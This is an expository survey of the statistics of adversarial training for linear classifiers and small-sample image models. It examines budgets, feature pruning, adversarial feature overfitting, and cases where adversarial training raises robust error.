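Very small budgets may discard nothing at all, because any budget below Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold gives an exact fit when parameters outnumber examples. A single training example is enough to see why. Let its label be 1 and its input have length 1, and let a be the model's prediction. The shortest weight vector that gives this prediction has length |a|, so under an ℓ2 attack the worst-case error is

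|1 − a| + ε|a|

Between a = 0 and a = 1, this changes at the rate ε − 1. The best prediction is therefore exactly 1, a perfect fit, when ε is below 1, and it jumps to 0, no fit, when ε is above 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches a perfect fit only as λ goes to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same jump in simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, at the budget their theorem predicts. In all their examples, the threshold also rose relative to the typical size of the inputs as they added features with the number of examples fixed. This counts against the view that adversarial training helps most when data are scarce, because a model trained with a modest budget is then more likely to fit every noisy label exactly. However, the ℓ∞ version chooses the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which can leave many features unused.

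How much an exact fit hurts depends on the data. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from genetic features. With 1,000 features, the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training, each at its best setting, had much lower test error than the smallest exact fit. As the number of features grew, the three methods came to perform about equally well.

### Choosing a budget without knowing the noise

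The usual guarantee for the lasso requires λ to match the strongest chance correlation, which is of order σ√(log p / n), but the developer rarely knows σ, the noise level in the labels. Adversarial regression avoids this problem because its penalty includes the mean absolute error. Near the true weights, this error grows in proportion to the noise, so the penalty rises with it. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for a budget of order √(log p / n), which does not depend on σ.

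They tested this idea on the wheat data by calculating a budget from randomly generated noise. The resulting model performed about as well as the lasso with λ chosen by five-fold cross-validation. In that method, the developer tries many values of λ and checks each on held-out parts of the training set.

The basic guarantee is only that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Xie and Huo obtain a faster rate when only s of the p features affect the label and the features are not too closely related to one another. The squared prediction error then shrinks like s·log p / n, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can achieve in the worst case. When data are scarce, however, the constants matter as well as the rate. The budget in their result is about 5.5√(log p / n), which is about 1.4 for 100 examples and 1,000 features scaled to typical size 1. If the labels are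 roughly normally distributed around zero, Ribeiro and colleagues' condition implies that any budget above about 1.25 sets every weight to zero, so the recommended budget would discard the signal along with the noise at that sample size.

Later work shows that other methods share this insensitivity to the noise level. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extend it to curved functions by letting the attacker perturb a transformed version of the input. With the default budget, their method often matched kernel ridge regression, the corresponding penalised method, with a cross-validated penalty. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, consider an attacker who can divide one budget unevenly across the whole training set. Limiting every example equally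 gives adversarial training, while limiting only the average squared perturbation gives the square-root lasso, which statisticians designed in 2011 to work without knowledge of the noise. Stefansson and colleagues prove that every method between these two is also insensitive to the noise level, and in their simulations the error fell at the same rate for all four versions tested. The benefit therefore seems to come from guarding against a worst case in general, and an equal budget for each example is only one way to do that.

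All these guarantees let the budget shrink as the training set grows. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) studies how fast it should shrink when the number of features is fixed. If the budget shrinks faster than 1/√n, the weights eventually behave as they would after standard training. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias it introduces outweighs the sampling error. At exactly 1/√n, an irrelevant feature has a positive chance of getting a weight of exactly zero, even in the limit. Budgets in norms other than ℓ∞, such as ℓ2, do not have this effect.

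A fixed budget is therefore an unsuitable regulariser for a growing training set, and Tsipras and colleagues used fixed budgets in their comparison. In the worked example, a budget of 3/√n is 0.3 at 100 examples but only 0.075 at 1,600. The smaller budget still excludes 99.7% of the noise features but now admits the real weak features. Standard accuracy at 1,600 examples is then 99.4%, compared with 98.8% for standard training and 97.7% for the fixed budget. But a developer who expects attacks of size 0.3 cannot reduce the budget just because the training set has grown.

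One way around this conflict is to set the budget according to the expected attack and control chance correlations with a separate penalty. In simulations where only a few of many features mattered, *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that adding an ℓ1 penalty to adversarial training improved test performance, even under ℓ∞ attacks, which already act somewhat like the lasso. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) analysed which norm the added penalty should use in binary classification and found that, when data are scarce, the choice matters more as the perturbations grow.

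### Whether the task has to ignore the perturbations

Tsipras and colleagues' augmentation argument works only if a good classifier should ignore the perturbations. MNIST nearly meets this condition, since most pixels are close to black or white and a change of 0.3 rarely hides a stroke. Photographs do not meet it, since changes people cannot see carry real information about the class, as Ilyas and colleagues showed. A critic could reasonably say that the gain on MNIST arose because the attack happened to suit the task.

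The worked example partly answers this objection by showing that adversarial training can help without strict invariance. An attack of 0.3 can reverse the example's 100 real weak features, which violates the condition, yet adversarial training still improved standard accuracy with fewer than about 500 training examples. The training set was too small to estimate those features well, so losing them hurt accuracy less than losing the noise helped it.

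Whether discarding weak features helps still depends on how much signal they hold together. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features of mean 0.03, a classifier trained on those features alone needs about 480 examples to match the strong feature's 95% accuracy. If their mean were 0.1, three examples would be enough, because the errors in so many estimates largely cancel out. Discarding the weak features would then reduce accuracy at almost any sample size. The case for pruning is therefore strongest when a few strong features carry most of the signal, which is also when the lasso works well.

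The attack must also leave those strong features usable. A mask over part of an image can hide the object itself. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) found that adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 attacked with 2 × 2 masks.

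## The view that adversarial training trusts the wrong weak features

The case for pruning assumes that a threshold on sample correlations removes weak features and keeps strong ones. But in a small sample, chance can make a weak feature look strong. Adversarial training then keeps that feature and may also discard weak features that the sample represents accurately. Lee and colleagues call this adversarial feature overfitting (AFO) and propose it as one reason adversarially trained classifiers are much less robust on new inputs than on training inputs.

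Proponents of this view claim that a robust classifier needs a score that varies little among inputs of the same class. They use the two-part model of the data to argue that adversarial training on a small sample can make that score vary more.

### Output variance and the size of the budget

The output variance of a linear classifier is the variance of its score, wᵀx, over the inputs of one class. It is measured for a fixed classifier, so it differs from the variation between classifiers trained on different samples.

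Lee and colleagues connect output variance with robustness through a model from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Inputs of class y follow N(yθ, σ²I), which means that the d features are independent, each with standard deviation σ, and that the vector θ holds their means. The length of θ is always √d, so a typical feature has a mean of size 1. The classifier uses the sample correlations as its weights, scaled to a total length of 1. For n training examples, let

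a(σ) = (2√n − 1) / (2√n + 4σ)

With high probability, the classifier's average margin is at least a(σ)·√d. Schmidt and colleagues use this to prove that the standard error is at most

exp(−d·a(σ)² / (2σ²))

and that the robust error under an ℓ∞ attack is at most β if

ε ≤ a(σ) − σ√(2 log(1/β) / d)

Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues compares a task with noise σ_s to an easier one with noise σ_r = νσ_s, where ν lies between 0 and 1. It gives a budget at which the guarantee on robust error in the easier task matches the guarantee on standard error in the harder one. To derive it, we put the standard-error bound for σ_s in place of β. The square root becomes a(σ_s)/σ_s, and the condition becomes ε ≤ a(σ_r) − ν·a(σ_s). Because a(σ) rises as the noise falls, this condition holds whenever

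ε ≤ (1 − ν)·a(σ_s) = (2√n − 1)(1 − ν) / (2√n + 4σ_s)

With n = 100 and σ_s = 1, the permitted budget is 0.40 if the noise is halved, 0.08 if it is cut by a tenth, and zero if it stays the same. Corollary 1 states that as σ_r falls, the permitted budget grows at a rate proportional to a(σ_s)/σ_s. Lee and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be more robust when its features have less variance.

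The theorem compares upper bounds on the errors, which may be far above the errors themselves. With unlimited data and means all of size 1, we can compare the actual errors. The standard error is Φ(−√d/σ_s) and the robust error is Φ(−(1 − ε)√d/σ_r), so they are equal when ε = 1 − ν. The theorem gives the same budget as n grows, so its conclusion holds in that case. But in these formulas, robustness depends on the ratio of the mean left after the attack to the standard deviation. The theorem can refer to the noise alone only because Schmidt and colleagues hold the means fixed.

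### Weak features that pass for the strong one

Lee and colleagues then return to the two-part model, with one strong feature and d weak ones. Their Assumption 1 is that, when data are scarce, some of the weak features have a sample distribution far from their true one. For simplicity, they suppose that c of the weak features look exactly like the strong feature in the sample:

| Features | Number | True distribution | Distribution in the sample |
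|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | N(y, σ_A²) | N(y, σ_A²) |
| Poorly sampled weak | c | N(ηy, σ_B²) | N(y, σ_A²) |
| Well-sampled weak | d − c | N(ηy, σ_B²) | N(ηy, σ_B²) |

As before, η is below 1 and σ_A is much smaller than σ_B. The classifier's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Let w_A be the weight on each of the c + 1 features that look strong, and w_B the weight on each well-sampled weak feature, so that

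(c + 1)w_A + (d − c)w_B = 1

Theorem 2 finds the weights that minimise the output variance on the sample, which is

(c + 1)w_A²σ_A² + (d − c)w_B²σ_B²

At the minimum, moving a little weight from one group to the other leaves the variance unchanged. This requires w_A·σ_A² = w_B·σ_B². Combining this with the constraint gives

w_B = σ_A² / ((d − c)σ_A² + (c + 1)σ_B²)

Since σ_A is much smaller than σ_B, this is close to 0. So the classifier with the least output variance on the sample ignores the well-sampled weak features and divides its weight among the features that look strong.

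Theorem 3 keeps the same groups of weights but measures the variance on the true distribution, where the c poorly sampled features have standard deviation σ_B. The output variance is now

w_A²(σ_A² + cσ_B²) + (d − c)w_B²σ_B²

and the balance condition becomes w_A(σ_A² + cσ_B²)/(c + 1) = w_B·σ_B². The solution is

w_B = (σ_A² + cσ_B²) / ((d − c)(σ_A² + cσ_B²) + (c + 1)²σ_B²) ≈ c / (cd + 2c + 1)

where the approximation drops σ_A². This weight is positive whenever c is at least 1. When c = 0, the exact formulas from both theorems reduce to σ_A²/(dσ_A² + σ_B²), which is close to zero. The sample and the true distribution then agree that the weak features should have almost no weight, which is the result for plentiful data.

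Theorem 3 depends on giving equal weight to all the features that look strong. Lee and colleagues write that this restriction does not change the best weights. That is correct for the sample, where those features are interchangeable, but not for the true distribution. Without the restriction, the true output variance is lowest when nearly all the weight is on x₁, and w_B is again close to zero. The positive w_B in Theorem 3 is therefore the best choice for a learner who has only the sample and so cannot tell the strong feature from its c imitators. Such a learner can reduce the damage by spreading some weight over features whose noise is independent of the imitators' noise.

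The last step of the argument uses the zero-weight lemma, by which adversarial training drives w_B to zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that training goes past the best value of w_B and that this overshoot is AFO.

### An example with 100 weak features

Let d = 100, c = 10 and σ_B = 1, and let σ_A be close to zero. With w_B = 0, each of the 11 features that look strong gets a weight of 1/11. The poorly sampled features then have 10/11 of the total weight, and the true output variance is 10 × (1/11)² ≈ 0.083.

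The minimum in Theorem 3 is at w_B = 10/1,021 = 0.0098 and w_A = 11/1,021 = 0.0108, where the output variance is 0.0098. Giving all 101 features equal weight would be almost as good. So the weights Lee and colleagues treat as ideal are close to a plain average, in which the strong feature has only about 1% of the weight.

Suppose training gradually lowers w_B from its ideal value:

| w_B | Output variance on the sample | True output variance |
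|---|---|---|
| 0.0098 | 0.0086 | 0.0098 |
| 0.005 | 0.0023 | 0.027 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

On the training data the score becomes steadier, while on new inputs it becomes more variable. By this measure, the classifier is overfitting.

### Whether lower output variance means higher robust accuracy

Lee and colleagues do not work out the robust accuracy of these classifiers. The calculations from here on are not from their paper.

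Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the exact robust error of a linear classifier when the features are normally distributed. For the ℓ∞ attack and weights that add up to 1, their formula makes the robust accuracy

Φ((μ − ε) / s)

where μ is the average margin before the attack and s is the standard deviation of the score. Dan and colleagues also give an example in which variance cannot be what matters. In one task, each of d features has a mean of 6/√d. In the other, a single feature has a mean of 6 and the rest have a mean of 0. Every feature has variance 1, so the best standard classifier has the same output variance in both tasks, and its standard error is about one in a billion. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 6/√d, no classifier does better than 50% on the first task. On the second, the best robust error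 is still about one in a billion when d = 10,000.

In the example with 100 weak features, the average margin is μ = w₁ + η(1 − w₁), where w₁ is the weight on the strong feature. Setting w_B to zero raises w₁ from 0.011 to 0.091, so it increases the average margin as well as the variance. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because it holds the mean fixed. With η = 0.3, μ rises from 0.308 to 0.364 and s rises from 0.099 to 0.287. The robust accuracies are:

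| Test budget ε | Minimum-variance weights | Weights with w_B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.2 | 86.1% | 71.5% |
| 0.28 | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| 0.3 | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| 0.35 | 33.4% | 51.9% |

The minimum-variance weights are better on clean inputs and under small attacks, but worse once ε exceeds about 0.28. Their average margin is 0.308, so an attack of size 0.35 makes the average margin negative. A small variance then hurts accuracy, because more of the scores fall on the wrong side.

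The zero-weight lemma applies only when ε is at least η, which is 0.3 here. Lee and colleagues' proof has the same condition because it relies on the attack reversing the sign of the well-sampled weak features. When ε is that large, the weights with w_B = 0 are more robust.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. The overall scale of the weights has no effect on predictions, so we can give a weight of 1 to each feature that looks strong and a weight of r to each well-sampled weak feature. After the attack, the margin has

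mean (1 − ε) + c(η − ε) + r(d − c)(η − ε)

variance σ_A² + cσ_B² + r²(d − c)σ_B²

If ε is at least η, raising r above zero cannot increase the mean and always adds variance. So r = 0 gives the highest robust accuracy in this family whenever that accuracy is above 50%. In the lemma, w_B goes to zero at exactly the budgets for which zero is the best value.

The classifier in the example still generalizes poorly. Its robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is close to 100% on the training sample but 58.8% on new inputs. A classifier that used only x₁ would reach nearly 100% on both. The difference comes from the weight on the ten poorly sampled features, and putting weight back on the well-sampled ones would not reduce it at this budget. This supports AFO's claim that misplaced trust in poorly sampled features hurts robust generalization, but not its claim that losing well-sampled features does.

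That loss does matter if attacks at test time are weaker than those in training. A classifier trained with a budget of 0.3 or more has a standard accuracy of 89.7%, about ten percentage points lower than with the minimum-variance weights.

### Training budgets below η

When the budget is smaller than η, the zero-weight lemma no longer applies, and Lee and colleagues' theorems do not show what adversarial training would do. Their constraint that non-negative weights add up to 1 makes this hard to study, because an ℓ∞ attack then takes exactly ε off every margin, whichever weights the classifier uses. With σ_A near zero, setting w_B = 0 gives every training example a margin of about 1, which is the highest average the constraint allows. By Jensen's inequality, any convex loss that falls as the margin rises is then lowest at about w_B = 0, with or without an attack. Standard training would therefore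 choose the same weights, so the constrained model gives no reason to attribute that choice to adversarial training in particular.

The earlier simplified classifier, with a strong ℓ2 penalty instead of the constraint, does separate the two methods, because adversarial training subtracts ε from every sample correlation. In the sample, the 11 features that look strong have a correlation of 1 and the 90 well-sampled weak features have a correlation of 0.3. Standard training thus gives the well-sampled features 0.3 times the weight of the others. Adversarial training gives them (0.3 − ε)/(1 − ε) times that weight, which is always less. In the following table, the training and test budgets are the same:

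| Budget ε | Relative weight on well-sampled features after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after standard training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| 0.35 | 0 | 38.9% | 51.9% |

Under the attack it trained against (ε = 0.2), adversarial training has a robust error of 19.3%, compared with 14.5% for standard training. The well-sampled features still carry a signal of 0.1 each after this attack, and together they could offset the noise from the imitators. Robust accuracy is highest when the well-sampled features have a relative weight of 0.56. Standard training gives them less than this, and adversarial training reduces their weight further.

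Adversarial training is the better method above a budget of about 0.29. AFO can therefore raise the robust error in this model, but only at budgets where the well-sampled weak features keep some of their signal. A feature whose mean exceeds the budget is defined here as robust, though it may be only weakly so. The harm therefore comes from losing weight on modestly robust features, whereas Lee and colleagues describe it as losing weight on non-robust ones.

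This affects the remedy they derive from their theory, which is to use soft labels to keep w_B from reaching zero. Soft labels train the classifier to be less than fully confident. In this model, keeping w_B above zero helps when the test attack is weaker than η and does harm otherwise. If soft labels improve robustness to stronger attacks, the theory of AFO does not explain why.

A year later, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), from the same group, took a different approach in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*. They start from nearly the same model but try to drive the weights on all non-robust features to zero. They add images from unrelated classes, which in their model share the weak features but not the strong one, and label each image as equally likely to belong to any class. If an attack shifts each feature by λ, the expected gradient is about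 (η + λ)/2 on the weight of a weak feature and λ/2 on the weight of the strong one, so gradient descent shrinks the weak features' weights faster. A weak feature that resembles the strong one in the original sample does not resemble it in the extra images, so it should lose weight as well. This fits the calculation above better than keeping w_B positive does, because removing such features is what helps when ε is at least η.

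Wang and colleagues likewise blame falsely memorised non-robust features for robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy still rises.

### How easily a weak feature can look strong

Lee and colleagues base Assumption 1 on Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for a standard error of 1% if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, where d is the number of features. Their guarantee of a 1% robust error, for budgets ε up to 0.25, needs 64ε²√d examples unless ε is very small. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.25, that is 400 examples. They also prove that when σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), every learning method needs on the order of ε²√d/log d examples to learn robustly.

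This does not imply Assumption 1. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, learning is hard because the effect of an ℓ∞ attack adds up over many imprecise weights, which can happen without any feature resembling a much stronger one. Whether weak features resemble much stronger ones has to be calculated separately.

The sample mean of a weak feature, adjusted for the sign of the label, follows N(η, σ_B²/n). It reaches the strong feature's mean of 1 with probability

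1 − Φ((1 − η)√n / σ_B)

For η = 0.3 and σ_B = 1, this gives:

| Training examples | Chance that a weak feature's sample mean reaches 1 | Weak features needed for ten to do so, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 89 |
| 10 | 1.3% | About 740 |
| 25 | 0.023% | About 43,000 |
| 50 | 0.00004% | About 27 million |
| 100 | About 1 in 800 billion | About 8 trillion |

The worked example has ten imitators among 100 weak features, which would be typical for a training set of three or four data points. With three data points, about 30 of the 100 weak features would also appear to have the wrong sign. Lee and colleagues leave this out by setting the other 90 features at their true mean and ruling out negative weights.

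The number of examples matters only relative to the noise, through n/σ_B². For instance, 100 examples with σ_B = 5 are equivalent to four with σ_B = 1. Data can therefore be scarce even in a fairly large dataset if the weak features are noisy enough, but the noise needed soon becomes extreme as the dataset grows. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, σ_B would have to be about 120 for one weak feature in ten to reach a sample mean of 1.

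Assumption 1 also requires the imitators to vary as little as the strong feature does. The Pearson correlation reflects both conditions. It divides by the spread of the feature and of the label, so it lies between −1 and 1, and it is close to 1 for the strong feature. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives its exact distribution for a normally distributed feature unrelated to the outcome: the squared correlation follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. With n = 10 examples, the squared correlation exceeds 0.9 for about one unrelated feature in 35,000. With 60 examples, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰. The weak features in this model have a small real correlation with the label, so they are somewhat more likely to imitate the strong feature closely, but this remains very unlikely outside tiny samples.

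According to the same paper, if the sample size is fixed, the largest chance correlation slowly approaches 1 as the number of features grows without limit. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates the growth with simulations of 60 examples and either 800 or 6,400 features. By the Beta formula, one unrelated feature in 800 has a correlation above about 0.41 and one in 6,400 above about 0.47, so eight times as many features raise the level by only 0.06.

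The strongest defence of Assumption 1 is that a model may build its own features. The simulations in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* also search for the best combination of any four variables, and there are about 17 billion ways to choose four from 800. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) studies the same problem for combinations of any size, motivated by researchers who search thousands of gene measurements for a few that predict an outcome. A combination chosen because it fits the sample can resemble a strong feature much more closely than any single variable does. But Lee and colleagues' theorems assume the features are given in advance, so they do not cover this kind of search.

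The assumption of perfect imitators can be weakened, because a weak feature only needs a sample correlation above the budget to keep some weight under adversarial training. Consider an example with 100 weak features with η = 0.3 and σ_B = 1, a strong feature with almost no noise, and a training and test budget of 0.5, where the sample means vary as they normally would. With 25 examples, about 16 weak features pass the threshold and hold roughly 77% of the total weight. Robust accuracy is then about 44%, which is worse than guessing but well above the 5% or so from standard training. With 100 examples, about two weak features pass and hold about 15% of the weight, and robust accuracy is 99.9%.

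## The view that adversarial training can raise even the error under attack

In the two-part model, adversarial training could raise the robust error only at moderate budgets, where the well-sampled weak features kept some of their signal. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Jacob Clarysse, Julia Hörrmann and Fanny Yang prove a stronger result for another kind of attack. In their linear model, every increase in the training budget raises the robust error when the noise features outnumber the training examples. The best training budget is then zero, even if the developer knows exactly which attack to expect.

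The result concerns directed attacks, which use the perturbation they are allowed to remove the information that identifies the class. For example, an attacker might darken only the bird in a photograph or put a small sticker on a stop sign. The change may be easy to see, but a person can still recognise the object, so the true label stays the same.

### Separating the training set by noise alone

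The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input is

x = (y·r/2, x̃), with x̃ ~ N(0, σ²I) in d − 1 dimensions

The first feature is the signal, and its sign always gives the right label. The other d − 1 features are pure noise. The attacker can change only the signal, and by at most ε < r/2, so the attack never reverses the signal's sign. A classifier that used only the signal would have zero robust error.

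When the noise features outnumber the n training examples, many other classifiers also fit the training set perfectly. Clarysse and colleagues study the robust max-margin classifier, which is the weight vector of length 1 with the largest minimum margin on the attacked training examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss under attack converges to the same direction, so this classifier represents the result of running adversarial training to completion.

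Suppose for a moment that a classifier ignores the signal. Let γ̃ be the largest margin it can give to every training example, and let θ̃ be the unit vector of noise weights that achieves it. To estimate γ̃, multiply each example's noise vector by its label, add up the results and use the sum as the weights. Independent noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an example's product with this sum comes mostly from its own term, which is about σ²(d − 1). The sum has length of about σ√(n(d − 1)), and dividing by it gives

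γ̃ ≈ σ√((d − 1)/n)

With d = 1,000, n = 50 and σ = 1, this is 4.47. On new inputs, the same combination of noise features has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. So in the sample, 999 useless features combine into what looks like one strong feature. A single weak feature, as in Lee and colleagues' theory, rarely looks strong in a sample of more than a handful of examples, but a combination can with 50.

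Now give the signal weight a and the noise direction θ̃ weight b, with a² + b² = 1. The smallest margin on the attacked training set is a(r/2 − ε_tr) + bγ̃, where ε_tr is the training budget. It is largest when (a, b) points the same way as (r/2 − ε_tr, γ̃), so the weights are proportional to

[r − 2ε_tr, 2γ̃·θ̃]

A larger training budget reduces the weight on the signal and leaves the noise part as it was.

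The geometry is easiest to see in two dimensions, with the signal on the horizontal axis and the noise direction θ̃ on the vertical axis. Let r = 12. The closest positive training examples lie at about (6, 4.47) and the closest negative ones at about (−6, −4.47). The max-margin boundary passes through the origin, perpendicular to the line joining these points. With a training budget of 4.5, the attack moves the points inwards along the horizontal axis to 1.5 and −1.5, which makes the line joining them much steeper. The weight vector is parallel to that line, so its angle to the signal axis grows from 37° to 71°. But the vertical gap between the classes exists only in the training sample, and new points of both classes scatter around zero on that axis.

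### The size of the increase

Let ε_te be the test budget. Under attack, a new input's margin is proportional to (r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te) plus noise with standard deviation σγ̃. This gives

robust error = Φ(−(r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te) / (σγ̃))

Theorem 3.1 of Clarysse and colleagues states this formula, which implies that the robust error rises strictly with ε_tr. Setting ε_te to 0 shows that the standard error rises too.

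With r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50, σ = 1 and a test budget of 4.5, standard training gives a robust error of Φ(−6 × 1.5/4.47) = Φ(−2.01), or 2.2%. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 raises it to Φ(−1.5 × 1.5/4.47) = Φ(−0.50), or 30.7%. The developer could not see this from the training set, because both classifiers get every attacked training example right and adversarial training gives the larger minimum margin on them, 4.71 compared with 3.87.

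The theorem also allows for luck in drawing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, γ̃ lies within

σ(√((d − 1)/n) ± (1 + √(2 log(2/δ)/n)))

In the example, this puts γ̃ between 3.09 and 5.85 with 95% probability, and anywhere in that range the robust error rises by at least 23 percentage points. Clarysse and colleagues give a simpler general bound. Write φ_min and φ_max for the values of σγ̃/(r/2 − ε_te) at the two ends of the range, and ε̃ for r/2 − φ_max/√2. The robust error then rises by at least

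Φ((r/2)/φ_min) − Φ((r/2 − min{ε_tr, ε̃})/φ_min)

This guarantees only about 9 points in the example. The proof also omits a factor of 2 from the exponent of the normal density. Correcting this changes ε̃ to r/2 − φ_max and lowers the guarantee to about 3 points. The exact formula does not depend on this step.

By that formula, the increase is about 23 points with 10 training examples, 29 with 50 and 16 with 200. With very few examples, standard training also fails under attack, which leaves less room for adversarial training to raise the error. With more examples, γ̃ shrinks. Once the noise features alone can no longer separate the training set, both methods put all their weight on the signal and make no errors. Because adversarial training never helps in this model, the model cannot explain why adversarial training overtakes standard training on larger sets of real images.

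### Standard error and susceptibility

Clarysse and colleagues explain the result by splitting the robust error in two. Susceptibility is the share of inputs whose predicted class the attack can change, whether or not the prediction was right to begin with. An input counts towards the robust error if the classifier already gets it wrong or if the attack changes the prediction, so

robust error ≤ standard error + susceptibility

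In the linear model, the robust error is also at least the standard error plus half the susceptibility, according to the published version of the paper. Clarysse and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers susceptibility but raises the standard error by more. The formulas give the following values for the example:

| Training budget | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
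| 0 | 0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 4.5 | 2.2% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 5.5 | 25.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| 5.9 | 44.7% | 7.9% | 48.7% |

Susceptibility rises with the training budget up to about 5.15, so the argument does not describe this range. Before the weights are rescaled to length 1, standard training gives new inputs an average margin of 36, of which the attack removes 27. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 gives an average margin of 9, of which the attack removes 6.75. The noise has a standard deviation of 4.47 in both cases, so it rarely outweighs the margin of 9 left after standard training but often outweighs the 2.25 left after adversarial training. Susceptibility falls only near a budget of 6, where the classifier almost ignores the signal and the attack therefore has little effect on its predictions, which are close to guesses.

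Clarysse and colleagues describe both regimes in an appendix, and their explanation works better when the signal is weaker. They simulated r = 6 with a test budget of 2.5, where, according to the formulas, susceptibility falls from 37% to 21% as the training budget rises from 0 to 2.5, while the standard error rises from 2% to 37%.

### Other attacks and other ways of choosing weights

Theorem 3.1 also covers small ℓ1 attacks, which change only the feature with the largest weight. In the example, the signal still has a weight of 1.5 after training with a budget of 4.5, while the classifier spreads its noise weight over 999 features, none of which gets more than about 0.5. The ℓ1 attack therefore changes the signal, just as the directed attack does.

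The theorem does not cover the ℓ∞ attacks used in most research on adversarial training. An ℓ∞ attack also moves the noise features, and the threshold rule suggests that a training budget between about 0.5 and 6 would remove all of these features in this model.

The result also depends on how training chooses among the classifiers that fit the data. Gradient descent favours weights with a small ℓ2 norm, while AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple classifiers, favours a small ℓ1 norm. Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training would raise AdaBoost's error under attack too, but in their own model this happens only when the training budget is close to r/2. If the ℓ1 norm is fixed, the smallest attacked margin is a weighted average of the signal's margin, r/2 − ε_tr, and the best margin from the noise, so it is largest when all the weight is on the larger of the two.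 The noise margin cannot exceed the largest sample correlation of any noise feature, about 0.5 in the example, while the signal's margin is still 1.5 at a budget of 4.5. The classifier with the largest margin would therefore use only the signal and make no errors.

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) also finds that an optimizer's bias toward certain weights affects robust generalization. In its experiments, the bias of gradient descent hurt robust generalization, while that of coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and tends to find weights with a small ℓ1 norm, helped it.

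### Birds, masks and hand gestures

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in images. They built a version of the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto random backgrounds, then trained a network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. One attack brightened or darkened only the bird, by up to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. With 20 training images, the robust error rose as they increased the attack budget used in training. When the training and test budgets were both 0.3, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training with fewer than about 200 images and a lower one with more.

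Early stopping, which ends training when the robust error on held-out images is lowest, narrowed the gap but did not close it. With early stopping and 20 training images, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training. Against a second attack, which blurred the bird as if it were moving, adversarial training raised the robust error with 20 images but lowered it with 50. The published version compares the methods at sample sizes where standard training already had a standard error below 10%, and adversarial training still did worse at the smallest of these. This suggests that the harm did not arise simply because the networks had learned too little. Two other network designs showed the same pattern under the lighting attack.

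The published version also tests undirected attacks on the same birds. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, adversarial training raised the standard error but lowered the robust error, even with 20 training images. It also lowered the robust error with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but this is weaker evidence because the network from standard training got every attacked image wrong, so adversarial training could not have done worse.

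On CIFAR-10, the attacker could black out any square of 2 × 2 pixels, about 0.4% of the image. Clarysse and colleagues trained four networks on 500 images, 50 from each class. During training, they used gradients to pick four promising positions for the mask and kept the most damaging one. At test time, they searched every position. The errors changed as follows from standard to adversarial training:

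| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

The explanation fits this case. Susceptibility fell in every network, but the standard error rose by 8 or 9 points. Susceptibility also makes the benefit look larger than it was, because it counts images that the network got wrong even without the attack. Subtracting the standard error from the robust error gives the share of images that the network classified correctly until the attack. For VGG11, this share was 15% after both kinds of training, so the attack broke as many correct predictions as before.

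The 2-point rise for ResNet34 could be chance. The two methods also differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Clarysse and colleagues tuned it for low robust error, and it ended up 100 to 300 times stronger in standard training, so weight decay may explain some of the gap.

Searching more mask positions during training raised the error under attack, because it lowered susceptibility but raised the standard error by more. Developers usually expect a stronger training attack to give a better defence. Clarysse and colleagues suggest that developers with few examples should avoid training on attacks that remove much class information, whatever attack they expect later. The researchers did not test this advice against other attacks.

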